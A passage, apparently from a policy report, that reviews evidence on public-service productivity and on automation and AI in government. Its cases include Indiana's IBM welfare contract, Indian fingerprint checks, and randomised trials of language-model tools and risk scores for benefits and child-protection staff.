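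Dunleavy and Carrera blame the department's culture most. The department had run 15-year IT programmes that were out of date as soon as it agreed them. Senior officials did not believe that people on benefits would ever be online, so from 2001 they rebuilt the service around call centres. By 2005 staff were missing half of all calls. A 2008 survey showed that 51% of claimants had broadband, but only about 340,000 of the department's 195 million annual contacts were online. That year a few officials put up a web page where people could register for Jobseeker's Allowance, and it soon drew more than 50,000 requests a month. The department processed none of them electronically. Call centre staff rang the applicants up to three days later and started again from the beginning.

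One rough estimate put the avoidable cost at up to £430 million in the jobcentres alone. Officials reject this estimate, arguing that face-to-face meetings with claimants helped keep growth in unemployment claims below forecast in the 2008 to 2010 recession, and so greatly limited the rise in benefit payments. Dunleavy and Carrera concede that the dispute is hard to settle. It shows a limit of their method, which counts claims processed but not whether claimants find jobs.

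They also plotted productivity in the three departments against earlier spending. IT's share of administrative costs explained 46% of the variation in productivity, and construction spending, which they used as a proxy for major reorganisation, explained 38%. Spending on consultants explained 1%. Dunleavy attributes the failure of outsourcing to contracts that fix a specification, so that every later change has to be renegotiated. In British government IT, people reckoned that £1 million of business won in open competition would grow to £6 million over the life of the contract.

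The correlation with IT is weak evidence of causation. Three departments over ten years give at most thirty data points, and a single department that spent heavily on computers and quickly became more productive for other reasons could produce the same slope. Dunleavy himself notes how few data points there are. A separate comparison of about 150 English hospital trusts found that greater use of IT went with higher productivity, but the link was statistically significant only after adjusting for the quality of care, and the full model explained only 16% of the variation. The Canadian economist Aled ab Iorwerth welcomed the book but gave more weight to management skill, and thought simply reporting output would prompt reform (ab Iorwerth (2013), in *Mastering Leviathan*).

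Martin's longer series supports the case for computers in tax collection. On his preferred measure, which allows for changes in the amount of tax available to collect, productivity fell by 0.5% a year between 1950 and 1980 and rose by 1.9% a year between 1980 and 2019. The turn came around 1984, when the Inland Revenue computerised Pay As You Earn, the system by which employers deduct income tax from wages. Because growth stayed higher for decades, Martin reads the improvement as more than a one-off gain. Public services need such lasting growth to offset rising pay.

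The agency's staffing records show that computerisation saved 6,260 posts between 1981 and 1991, while other efficiency measures saved 6,490 and simpler law saved 3,200. Extra work added 8,330 posts, so computers by themselves would not have reduced the workforce. Tax policy also changed during these years, and Martin thinks that the high rates of the earlier period may have encouraged avoidance and held productivity down. Some of the improvement in productivity may therefore have had nothing to do with computers.

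American figures give a partial check. Martin cites Jensen and Lagakos, who found that the tax collected per dollar of the US tax agency's spending grew by 1.4% a year between 1867 and 2017. His nearest British equivalent grew by 1.0% a year between 1850 and 2019. Most of the American growth came in the earlier part of the period, whereas British growth sped up after 1984. If computers were the main cause of the British acceleration, we would expect American growth to have sped up late as well.

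Recent ONS figures reverse the ranking of the departments. Social security administration was 18.1% more productive in 2023 than in 2019, the largest gain of any service. The ONS attributes the growth in output mainly to Universal Credit, which replaced several older benefits, and says inputs probably fell because temporary staff left. Tax administration, the earlier success, was 7.8% less productive than in 2019. Both deal mostly in information, so the type of work alone doesn't determine whether productivity rises. The social security figure suggests that a department can catch up quickly once it redesigns the benefit as well as the website, though the ONS still labels both series as in development.

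### Thirty years of reform, costs and complaints

In *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon asked whether three decades of British reform had delivered what ministers promised. They studied central government from about 1980 to 2010, judging cost by running costs and performance by formal complaints and court challenges. They found that the running costs of civil departments rose by about two-fifths after inflation, even though the civil service lost a third of its staff. Outsourcing drove the increase, not civil servants' pay levels. A smaller payroll is therefore poor evidence of a cashable saving, because the bill may only have moved to contractors.

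Complaints to ombudsmen rose sharply over the period. Hood and Dixon add, in a summary for a University of Oxford blog, that legal challenges roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s. After that, immigration cases kept climbing steeply while the rest stayed fairly stable. Challenges that succeeded or got past the first stage also increased, but much less. They conclude that case-handling got worse, but leave open by how much.

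The findings are less damning than they first look. Running costs fell as a share of total public spending, so each pound spent on administration supported more public spending. Costs also rise when departments do more work, which is why Dunleavy and Carrera divide by output. More complaints can mean that objecting has become easier, which would be an improvement in contestability. Successful challenges are a better sign of bad decisions, and they grew less than complaints did. In his review of the book, the historian Hugh Pemberton accepted that reform had failed on both counts but called for comparisons with other countries (Pemberton (2017), in *The New Public Management*). Without them, one can't tell how Britain would have fared with fewer reforms.

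### Looking for AI in the totals

The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) reports that 42% of public sector organisations in a 2024 pilot survey had tested, used or planned to use AI. That figure counts a council that has run one chatbot trial together with a hospital that uses AI every day. The productivity series don't record which services use AI.

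A large effect in a small service would not show up in the total either. Social security and tax administration, two obvious candidates for automation, make up about 2.2% of public service spending. If AI made both 20% more productive in a single year, total productivity would rise by a little over 0.4%. The November revision to the 2025 figure was almost the same size, and the confidence interval for that year is more than ten times as wide.

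For much council work, even a national transformation would not show up in the productivity statistics. If AI helped English social workers complete 25% more care assessments in the same hours, the ONS would record the same inputs, the same output and no gain, because it doesn't count assessments. If councils instead did the same number of assessments with fewer staff, measured output would fall along with inputs, and productivity would again not change. By contrast, the ONS counts planning and other overheads as a cost of adult social care but not as part of its output, so cutting them raises measured productivity even if the planning was useful.

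A council that wants to know whether new software has raised its productivity has to keep its own series of figures. Dunleavy advises starting with two or three measures of output, comparing them with staff and other costs, and keeping the definitions unchanged for several years. For benefit decisions, it would make sense to add the number overturned by reviewers and tribunals, since a fall in cost means little if that number is rising. Even a careful series for one council can't separate the effect of new software from that of a reorganisation, a change in the law or a recession in the same year. Separating them requires a comparison with similar councils that got the software later or not at all.

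## Natural experiments with earlier automation

When some places get new software earlier than others, researchers can use the places still waiting to estimate roughly what would have happened without it, provided both groups were otherwise changing in much the same way. Economists call this a natural experiment. Such experiments are rare because governments often switch everyone at once, as Australia and the Netherlands did with the automated welfare systems that later failed. Sometimes a government lets researchers draw lots for the order, which makes the comparison more reliable. The systems in these studies, such as call centres, police databases, fingerprint readers and online forms, are older than today's AI, but like AI they were meant to provide more or better service for the money.

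### Indiana's call centres

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced that the state would modernise its welfare system, which he described as wasteful and full of errors and fraud. That December the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. People would apply for and renew their benefits online or by phone, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees would move to IBM's call centres. State officials would still make the final decision on each claim.

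Indiana switched 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Under the old system, a local caseworker had guided each family through the forms. After the switch, each call went to a different operator, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. In December 2007, when only the first 12 counties had switched, 11,000 documents were unprocessed. By early 2009 the backlog had grown to nearly 283,000.

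One missing document could lead to a refusal of benefits, and staff often treated mistakes on a form as a refusal to cooperate. The notices didn't specify the mistake, so claimants didn't know what to dispute. Some call centre workers recommended refusals just to make their processing times look better. According to the state's later lawsuit, one woman lost her health cover and then her food stamps because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had phoned to explain.

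Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, after 59 of its 92 counties had switched. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this partial rollout to measure the new system's effects. They linked records of nearly 3 million benefit recipients to tax data and compared the change in enrolment in the 59 counties with the change in 31 others. They left out the state's two most populous counties because no automated county resembled them. This difference-in-differences comparison helps separate the effect of automation from that of the recession that began during the rollout. In the counties that switched in 2008, the share of people on food stamps fell by 3% or less in the first six months, but it was rising steadily in the rest of the state, so the true effect was larger.

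| | Cash assistance (TANF) | Food stamps (SNAP) | Health cover (Medicaid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| Fall in enrolment after one year | 24% | 15% | 4% |
| Average fall over three years | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Gap six years after the switch | None | 3%, but could be chance | 2% |

The benefits with the most frequent renewals lost the most people. Families on cash assistance may have been poorer and less able to cope, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% for cash assistance and 4.2% for food stamps, and hardly changed for Medicaid. These were the same people dealing with the same call centres, so the renewal procedures explain most of the difference, since each renewal is another chance for something to go wrong. Medicaid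 claimants may also have had help from hospitals, which want their patients to be insured.

Several checks support the comparison. Food stamp enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups of counties for 18 years before the switch, and unemployment moved similarly before and after it. The switch had no detectable effect on enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle. Food stamp enrolment also fell relative to a weighted mix of other states, by up to about 10%. But whole groups of counties switched together, which leaves few independent comparisons. When Wu and Meyer allow for this, there is still evidence of a fall in food stamps and cash assistance, though it is weaker, and the fall in Medicaid could be due to chance.

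The study also cannot show how much of the damage came from the software, because Indiana outsourced the work, centralised it, scanned the files and removed the local caseworkers at the same time.

### Who dropped out, and who paid

Wu and Meyer found that the change had opposite effects on new applicants and existing recipients. It mostly deterred better-off people from applying. But the people who lost food stamps they already had were poorer than those who normally leave. Their past incomes were 7.9% lower, their rate of disability was 5.1% higher, and they had been receiving food stamps for longer. A manager who looked only at the people still receiving food stamps might have thought the system was working, because they had slightly lower past incomes and higher rates of disability than they would have had without the change, so the money seemed to be going to needier people.

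Some of the people who dropped out probably did not qualify. Reducing fraud had been one of the aims, and the share of food stamp cases that Indiana overpaid fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The state made fewer wrong payments but probably more wrong refusals. Wu and Meyer consider this a bad trade because the wrong refusals fell largely on the neediest. However, their data show how poor people were, but not whether each person who left was still entitled to help.

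Bhardwaj and Tabak (2023), in *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, used the same staggered rollout and found losses beyond the benefits themselves: more debts in collection, more bankruptcies, lower credit scores and more property crime. Their paper is unpublished, and the findings depend on the same comparison between counties. Still, the full cost per decision includes losses of this kind, which an agency's accounts leave out.

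Indiana cancelled the contract in late 2009 and moved to a "hybrid" system, in which local offices again decided who was eligible and claimants could more easily meet staff in person. This required more staff and office space. The state and IBM sued each other, and the case lasted until the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). The majority upheld damages of $128 million, nearly all of it for the extra cost of the hybrid system. That cost may have been higher, because the award reached the contract's $125 million cap on this kind of damages. IBM had to pay $78.2 million after subtracting the fees the state owed it.

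Justice Slaughter dissented on the damages, arguing that IBM had never agreed to provide local offices and that the state had chosen to buy a better service than the one in the contract. If he was right, the state had underestimated from the start what a working service would cost, and much of its expected saving came from leaving out the staff who helped people apply. Slaughter also expected future suppliers to charge more to cover the risk of such a ruling.

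### Changing the work as well as the equipment

American police departments bought many computers without outsourcing their work. Garicano and Heaton (2010), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed departments from 1987 to 2003 and found that more computing by itself was not associated with less crime or a higher share of crimes solved. An earlier version (Garicano and Heaton, 2007) reported that it was associated with more administration and more highly educated officers. Computers also made some departments look worse, because recorded crime rises when crimes are easier to record. A council that made it easier for residents to report neglect of older people would look worse for the same reason.

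Productivity did improve where police departments combined computers with certain management practices, such as those of Compstat, which New York's police introduced in the 1990s. Under Compstat, commanders meet regularly to review up-to-date crime figures for each area, and the officer in charge of an area has to explain what is being done about them. In Bovens's terms, the computers helped when a forum used their output to ask questions.

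This is weaker evidence than Indiana's, because police departments chose when to buy computers and how to manage themselves. Garicano and Heaton adjusted for differences between departments, but a well-run department might have improved anyway. A later report by RAND, an American research organisation, recommends recording whether the police have bought systems, how they use them and for what purposes.

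An Indian study provides firmer evidence because researchers and the state government randomized the order of the rollout. Andhra Pradesh used "smartcards", which check the holder's fingerprints, to pay pensions and the wages of people on a rural public works scheme. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) compared subdistricts that got the cards early with others that got them late. The experiment covered 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, and the researchers surveyed 8,000 households. Although the state introduced the cards only partially, wages from the public works scheme arrived faster and more predictably, less of the money went missing on the way, and access to the schemes did not suffer. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that the time saved by workers on the scheme was alone worth as much as the project cost. Recipients overwhelmingly preferred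 the new system.

Andhra Pradesh had changed how it paid people as well as how it identified them, with banks paying through an agent in each village instead of through post offices. Payments became quicker for everyone in the villages that switched, whether or not they had a card, while theft fell mainly among people who had one. This suggests that the new payment arrangements sped up payments and the fingerprint checks reduced theft, although the researchers could not randomise the two separately. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, the state also had more administrative capacity than many others in India and put a lot of political effort into the project, so a weaker government might not get the same results.

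The effect of automation also depends on what officials did before it. In Tajikistan, firms used to hand in their tax declarations to an official in person every month. In *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022) gave randomly chosen firms training and help to file online. Online filing cut the time firms spent on taxes by 40%. Firms that had been more likely to evade doubled their tax payments, while the others paid less tax and fewer bribes. Officials had probably been colluding with some firms and extorting money from others.

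Removing the official therefore helped honest firms in Tajikistan, but poor families in Indiana were hurt by the loss of caseworkers, who had been filling gaps in the forms and catching mistakes. Indiana's new system had nobody to do this. The Tajik firms also had help with their new system, at least at the start. The Tajik study measured savings for firms, so it offers little guidance on whether online filing makes a tax office cheaper to run.

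### When the check fails

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), who also studied the smartcards, got a very different result with food rations in the state of Jharkhand. India sells subsidised grain through local ration shops, and some shopkeepers illegally sell part of it on the open market. To prevent this, Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint linked to their national ID number. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* combines a randomised rollout of this check with a natural experiment on the changes that followed.

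At first the fingerprint check did not reduce theft, because a customer could pass it and still get less grain than the shopkeeper wrote down. The check also shut out some households that had not linked an ID number to their ration card. The state then used the records from the fingerprint machines to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Theft fell sharply. But if a shop no longer had the grain shown in the records, it had less to give its customers, who had done nothing wrong. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

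Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition. Both states used fingerprints to prevent theft, but in Andhra Pradesh people without a card could still collect their money. This fallback let some fraud continue, since a thief could also claim to have no card. Jharkhand removed much of this leeway, and much of the resulting harm fell on the poor. Indiana's fallback was to let claimants appeal or apply again, but either could take months, which is too long for someone who needs food stamps.

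A council that uses software to check documents faces the same choice when the system can't read a bank statement. It can keep paying while an official looks at the statement, or stop paying until the claimant sorts it out. Continuing to pay takes staff time and leads to some wrong payments. Stopping looks cheaper, partly because some people will give up their claims.

### Cheaper processing or fewer claimants

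Suppose a benefits office pays 10,000 people £100 a month each and spends £10 a month per person on administration. New software cuts administration to £8 per person, but 1,000 people lose their benefit during the changeover. Monthly spending falls from £1.1 million to £972,000, a saving of £128,000.

| Source of the monthly saving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cheaper processing of the 9,000 remaining claims | £18,000 |
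| No more administration for the 1,000 who left | £10,000 |
| No more benefit for the 1,000 who left | £100,000 |

Only 14% of the saving comes from better software. The rest is a real saving if the 1,000 people were not entitled to the money, but if they were, they lose £100,000 a month. The unit cost falls by 20% in both cases. If central government refunds the benefit, as it mostly does with Housing Benefit, the council itself saves only £28,000 and central government saves the other £100,000. Indiana was in a similar position, because the federal government paid for the food stamps that people stopped receiving.

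To tell these savings apart, an office has to count how many people start, renew and lose a benefit, then check a sample of those who left to see whether they still qualified. It also has to wait long enough for people to come up for renewal. When Indiana switched its last group of counties in May 2008, the first group had been using the system for seven months. Medicaid recipients renew once a year, so if renewals were spread evenly, about two in five recipients in the first counties had not yet had to renew under the new system. A six-month pilot of a benefit with yearly renewals would miss about half of the renewals.

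## Randomised trials of AI with caseworkers

Wu and Meyer had to argue that Indiana's counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers running a large enough randomised trial don't need that argument, because they draw lots to decide which officials, claims or families get the tool. Any other differences between the two groups, such as in the officials' experience or the difficulty of the claims, are then due to chance, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

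Randomised trials still have limits. Officials who know they are being studied may work more carefully, and a small trial can miss a real effect. The result also applies only to trial conditions, which may be calmer than an ordinary week in a benefits office.

Randomised trials of AI with caseworkers are still rare. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide from a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, warns that completed studies are scarce and that usage data cannot show whether an AI system improves outcomes. The trials with caseworkers cover language-model assistants in benefits work and risk scores in child protection.

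### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

In the United States, people who lose their job can usually claim unemployment insurance if they earned enough beforehand and were not at fault. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, an adjudicator (the official who decides the claim) sends them follow-up questions. Replies can take weeks, and a badly chosen question can lead to another round of questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe a tool for this task that they built with Colorado's labour department. They had watched adjudicators and seen many copy questions from personal spreadsheets and edit them to fit each claim.

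The tool used two language models. One read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The other drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose, following any instructions the adjudicator added. The adjudicator then edited, deleted or added questions. Neither model recommended whether to pay the claim.

Claimants' records could not leave the agency's own systems, so Magesh and colleagues could not use the strongest commercial models. They instead adapted a small version of Llama 3, which anyone can download, using 46,000 examples from past claims. The examples came from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, so that the model would learn to imitate good questions.

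Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators handled about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and a random draw decided who started with it. Because adjudicators differ a great deal, comparing each one's work with and without the tool gives a more precise result than comparing two groups of four.

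The trial produced 788 drafts. Six quality assurance staff and senior managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written either. Some pairs included the questionnaire that the agency had sent, or a model draft that no adjudicator had edited.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, with a p-value of 0.8. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a saving of about half a minute to a loss of about half a minute. The tool sped up some claims that were already quick. On complex claims, adjudicators saved time on writing but spent it editing the draft to address the details that mattered. Even if the four-second saving were real, it would add up to about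 111 hours over 100,000 claims, or three weeks of one official's time.

Average quality did not detectably improve either. Questionnaires grew slightly, from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which could spare claimants a second round or give them more to answer. Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without the tool, although Magesh and colleagues had worried that easier drafting would lead them to send unnecessary questions.

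All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and half believed it saved time. Non-random pilots of office assistants such as Copilot often rely on such opinions, which here would have supported a purchase that the measured results did not.

### Why the model beat the old questionnaires but did not help the staff

In the blind comparisons, the quality staff preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had actually sent, yet giving adjudicators the same model did not improve their work.

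| Drafts compared | What the quality staff preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone and questionnaire originally sent | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 |
| Trial adjudicator without AI and questionnaire originally sent | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 |
| Trial adjudicator with AI and trial adjudicator without AI | No detectable difference | 750 |
| Trial adjudicator with AI and model alone | Clear preference for the adjudicator with AI | 202 |

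The second row explains most of this, because the adjudicators in the trial also wrote better questionnaires than the old ones, without any AI. The original questionnaires were easy to improve on, and the model improved on them but not on the work of the people in the trial. If the agency had given its staff the tool and compared their new drafts with last year's, it would have seen a large improvement and credited it to AI.

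It is unclear why the trial adjudicators did so much better than the people who had originally handled the claims. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that the participants were better than average, since managers helped choose them and some had volunteered. If so, a typical adjudicator might gain more from the tool than they did.

The trial's working conditions may also have been easier than usual. The adjudicators had no backlog to clear, and the test system showed them the relevant information on one screen. If this explains the improvement, the agency could get some of it with a better screen and more staff, without a language model. The remaining possibility is a Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they are in a study. That improvement would probably fade.

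The trial cannot separate these explanations. Magesh and colleagues expect the model to improve quality in practice, particularly in a crisis, when agencies hire many inexperienced people at once. That is plausible, but nobody in the trial was inexperienced or in a hurry. They also describe the preference for the model over the old questionnaires as significant, but it comes from 90 comparisons and has a p-value of 0.1, which is weaker evidence than "significant" implies.

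The tool may have reduced the differences between adjudicators. Two of them said that it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, the quality staff clearly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to theirs. With it, the gap disappeared, and these two asked roughly one more question per claim. This matters because a claimant's chances should not depend on which official handles the claim. But the finding is based on only two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by their answers to a survey taken after they had used the tool. A larger trial with new recruits would test the effect properly.

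Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Their edits improved the drafts, as the last row of the table shows, so human review in this trial was more than a formality.

### A chatbot for benefits advisers

Caseworkers at charities advise many Americans on whether and how to apply for benefits, but don't decide claims. One caseworker may have to know the rules of a dozen programmes. Nava, a company that builds digital services for government, developed a chatbot for caseworkers that looks up rules in approved sources and links to them. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate that it improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%.

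Nava's 40% figure comes from a randomised experiment, which *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The researchers gave 125 Los Angeles caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, each concerning an invented client. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. Those answering alone got 49.0% right, and those shown suggestions got 70.4%. The difference is 21.4 percentage points, a 44% increase over 49.0%, so Nava's 40% must be a rounded relative increase, not a gain of 40 points.

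For the experiment, Gosciak and colleagues prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o models instead of using Nava's live chatbot. They had experts check the suggestions and controlled how many wrong ones each caseworker saw, so they could measure how the benefit changes with the chatbot's accuracy.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over no suggestions |
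|---|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

More than half of the caseworkers who received suggestions got nearly perfect ones, which raises the average. On the same sets of test questions, Nava's real chatbot got between 76% and 82% right, so a realistic estimate of its benefit would lie between 8 and 24 points. Clients do not ask multiple-choice questions, and in a separate check on 89 questions, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 85% to 76% when the answers were open-ended instead of multiple-choice.

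The caseworkers also had to answer without looking anything up, though in their real work they can search the web or open the policy manual. The 49% therefore measures what they could recall or work out on the spot. The experiment shows that caseworkers answer better with good suggestions than from memory, but not that a chatbot would help them more than the manual. The researchers made the test difficult on purpose by basing the questions on mistakes that government officials make in food stamp cases. Caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled situations they met in their work.

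The suggestions did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without, and with the real chatbot they would also have to type in the question.

### What a wrong suggestion does

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on questions that caseworkers could have answered alone. Gosciak and colleagues compared results on the 35 questions that had both a right and a wrong suggestion.

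| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so the chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time to break even. On a hard question, the gain is 45 points and the loss only 9, so a chatbot that was right 17% of the time would help. The 81% is very approximate because there were only four easy questions, and a real chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones. In general, caseworkers benefit most if they use the chatbot for the rules they don't know, but they would have to recognise which rules those are.

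Caseworkers were poor at judging the chatbot's accuracy. The correlation between the perceived and actual accuracy of its suggestions was 0.04, or practically zero. Caseworkers followed about 70% of the suggestions regardless of quality, which explains why their scores stopped rising once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they overruled good advice.

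They regard caseworkers ignoring good advice as a bigger problem than the chatbot's wrong answers, at least if chatbots keep improving. That depends partly on who is harmed. When a caseworker ignores good advice, the client is no worse off than without the chatbot. When a caseworker wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, that person may never apply. There is then no refusal, no letter giving reasons and nothing to appeal, so nobody who could correct the mistake finds out about it.

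### Fourteen weeks of ordinary use

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The pilot had a comparison group but did not randomly assign caseworkers to it. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher where managers encouraged it and staff took part in training, and at organisations that saw clients briefly instead of working with them for months.

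Caseworkers' reasons for not using the chatbot were mostly practical. According to Nava PBC, some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed. Others already knew the answer, preferred the official websites, or feared that the chatbot's rules were out of date. The pilot version also couldn't list local shelters or hotlines, which clients often need. A chatbot that staff open once a week will have little effect on the cost of a service, even if it performs well in a test.

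The pilot didn't clearly show whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier. Chen and colleagues call the evidence promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and many people didn't answer the final survey. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of the same evaluation, states that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules, which is a firmer finding than the researchers reported.

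### Risk scores in child protection

The strongest trial evidence that AI can improve a public service comes from a risk score, which gives staff less to read than a chatbot does. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30% of reports, and they decide on each one in minutes, using the caller's account and any records about the family.

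The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the agency was to remove a child from home within two years. The chance was below 0.5% for a child who scored 1 and 48% for a child who scored 20. Its developers built the score from about 500,000 past records, using a form of logistic regression. It drew mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and left out race, ethnicity and disability. It also left out the new allegation, so a child with no history could score 1 on the day someone reported serious abuse. The social workers knew this, and their managers told them not to decide on the score alone.

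The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomised, by household, whether the team could see the score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group, so the trial compares having the score throughout with never having it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured the results using statewide hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the score's developers controlled. They combined six types of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into one index. Children whose team could see the score did better on this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the others, a gap about nine times the size of the improvement.

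The paper's most quotable result is a 21% fall in hospital admissions for injuries, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six types of visit fell, but none significantly at the usual 5% level. The share of children with the very worst outcomes fell by 60%, but that group is by definition 1% of the sample, or about 47 children, and the researchers had not planned this test in advance. The evidence for a benefit is good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

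The number of investigations did not change, and social workers did not investigate more children with high scores. They shifted investigations towards children who were in fact more likely to come to harm, and away from healthier ones. To find out why, Grimon and Mills examined the teams' meeting notes. When the score was available, the teams seemed to talk more about matters it left out, such as changes in a family's circumstances. Social workers could already look up nearly everything the score used, but Grimon and Mills think a quick summary of the family's past let the team concentrate on the present allegation. The notes fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

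This would explain why following the score more strictly might not help. A child with a long history may already have a social worker, so another investigation adds little. Legal and practical obstacles kept Grimon and Mills from testing a system that decided by itself. Their simulations suggest such a system would have done worse than social workers who could see the score, although simulations are weaker evidence than the trial.

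The findings on race are less certain. Without the score, the agency investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with similar risk. With it, the gap among low-scoring children largely disappeared, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also seemed to narrow. An earlier version of the paper reported this narrowing as highly significant, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how a software command handled their data. The corrected estimates could be due to chance.

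### Northampton County

In Northampton County, also in the United States, supervisors who decided which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the usual records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

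Staff in Northampton did more for the children whom the score ranked highest, while in Colorado the score changed which families staff investigated, but without that pattern. The trials do not contradict each other on placements, because Grimon and Mills had only about a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change in them. But they suggest that the effect of giving staff a score depends on the stage at which they see it and what they can do about it.

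The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than the hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted concern, so more placements could reduce reports even if the wrong children were placed. Reports also depend on who is watching the child. In Colorado, when the score was available, new reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, though either change could be due to chance. Neither later reports nor hospital records are enough to establish whether each additional placement was justified, which matters because placement separates a child from their parents.

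Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. This is reassuring, but a trial can detect a gap only if it includes enough children from each group. Audits of similar scores have also raised concerns about the past decisions used to train them.

### Costs, appeals and stronger models

None of these results amounts to a cashable saving. In Colorado's unemployment office, adjudicators took as long as before. In its child protection teams, discussions were not significantly shorter and the number of investigations stayed the same. Grimon and Mills include a cost-benefit analysis and see a case for wider use, but the benefit is fewer harmed children. Any money saved on hospital visits goes to whoever pays for the health care, usually not the child protection agency. The Northampton score led to more placements and services for high-risk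 children, which probably raised the agency's spending, so a risk score can improve a service while making it more expensive for the agency that runs it.

The unemployment trial measured the smallest part of the full cost per decision. Four seconds of an official's time at £20 an hour is worth about 2p. If each wrong decision costs £400, as in the earlier example, better questions that prevented one error in every hundred claims would be worth £4 per claim, or about 180 times as much. The trial used closed claims, so nobody received or answered the new questions. Magesh and colleagues leave the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals to future research, though these outcomes would show whether claimants and the agency were better off.

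The child protection trials did not test whether people can challenge a score-assisted decision. In Colorado the social workers saw no explanation of why a score was high or low. The several hundred factors that the model could use are public, but the developers agreed with the county not to disclose which ones it uses. A parent who believed that a mistaken record had led to an investigation could not find out whether that record had affected the score.

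Under the pressure of a backlog, adjudicators might send far more than 22% of the unemployment tool's drafts unedited. That would save time, which the tool did not do in the trial, and the questionnaires might still be better than the agency's old ones. But the drafts would lose the editing that improved them, and claimants would receive questions that no official had properly considered.

The models in these trials are also old. The Colorado model was small even when the researchers chose it, and agencies can now run much more capable ones on their own computers. Better drafts would need less editing, so a new trial might well find that AI saves time. However, an adjudicator still has to read the claim to judge whether the questions are right, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that reading.

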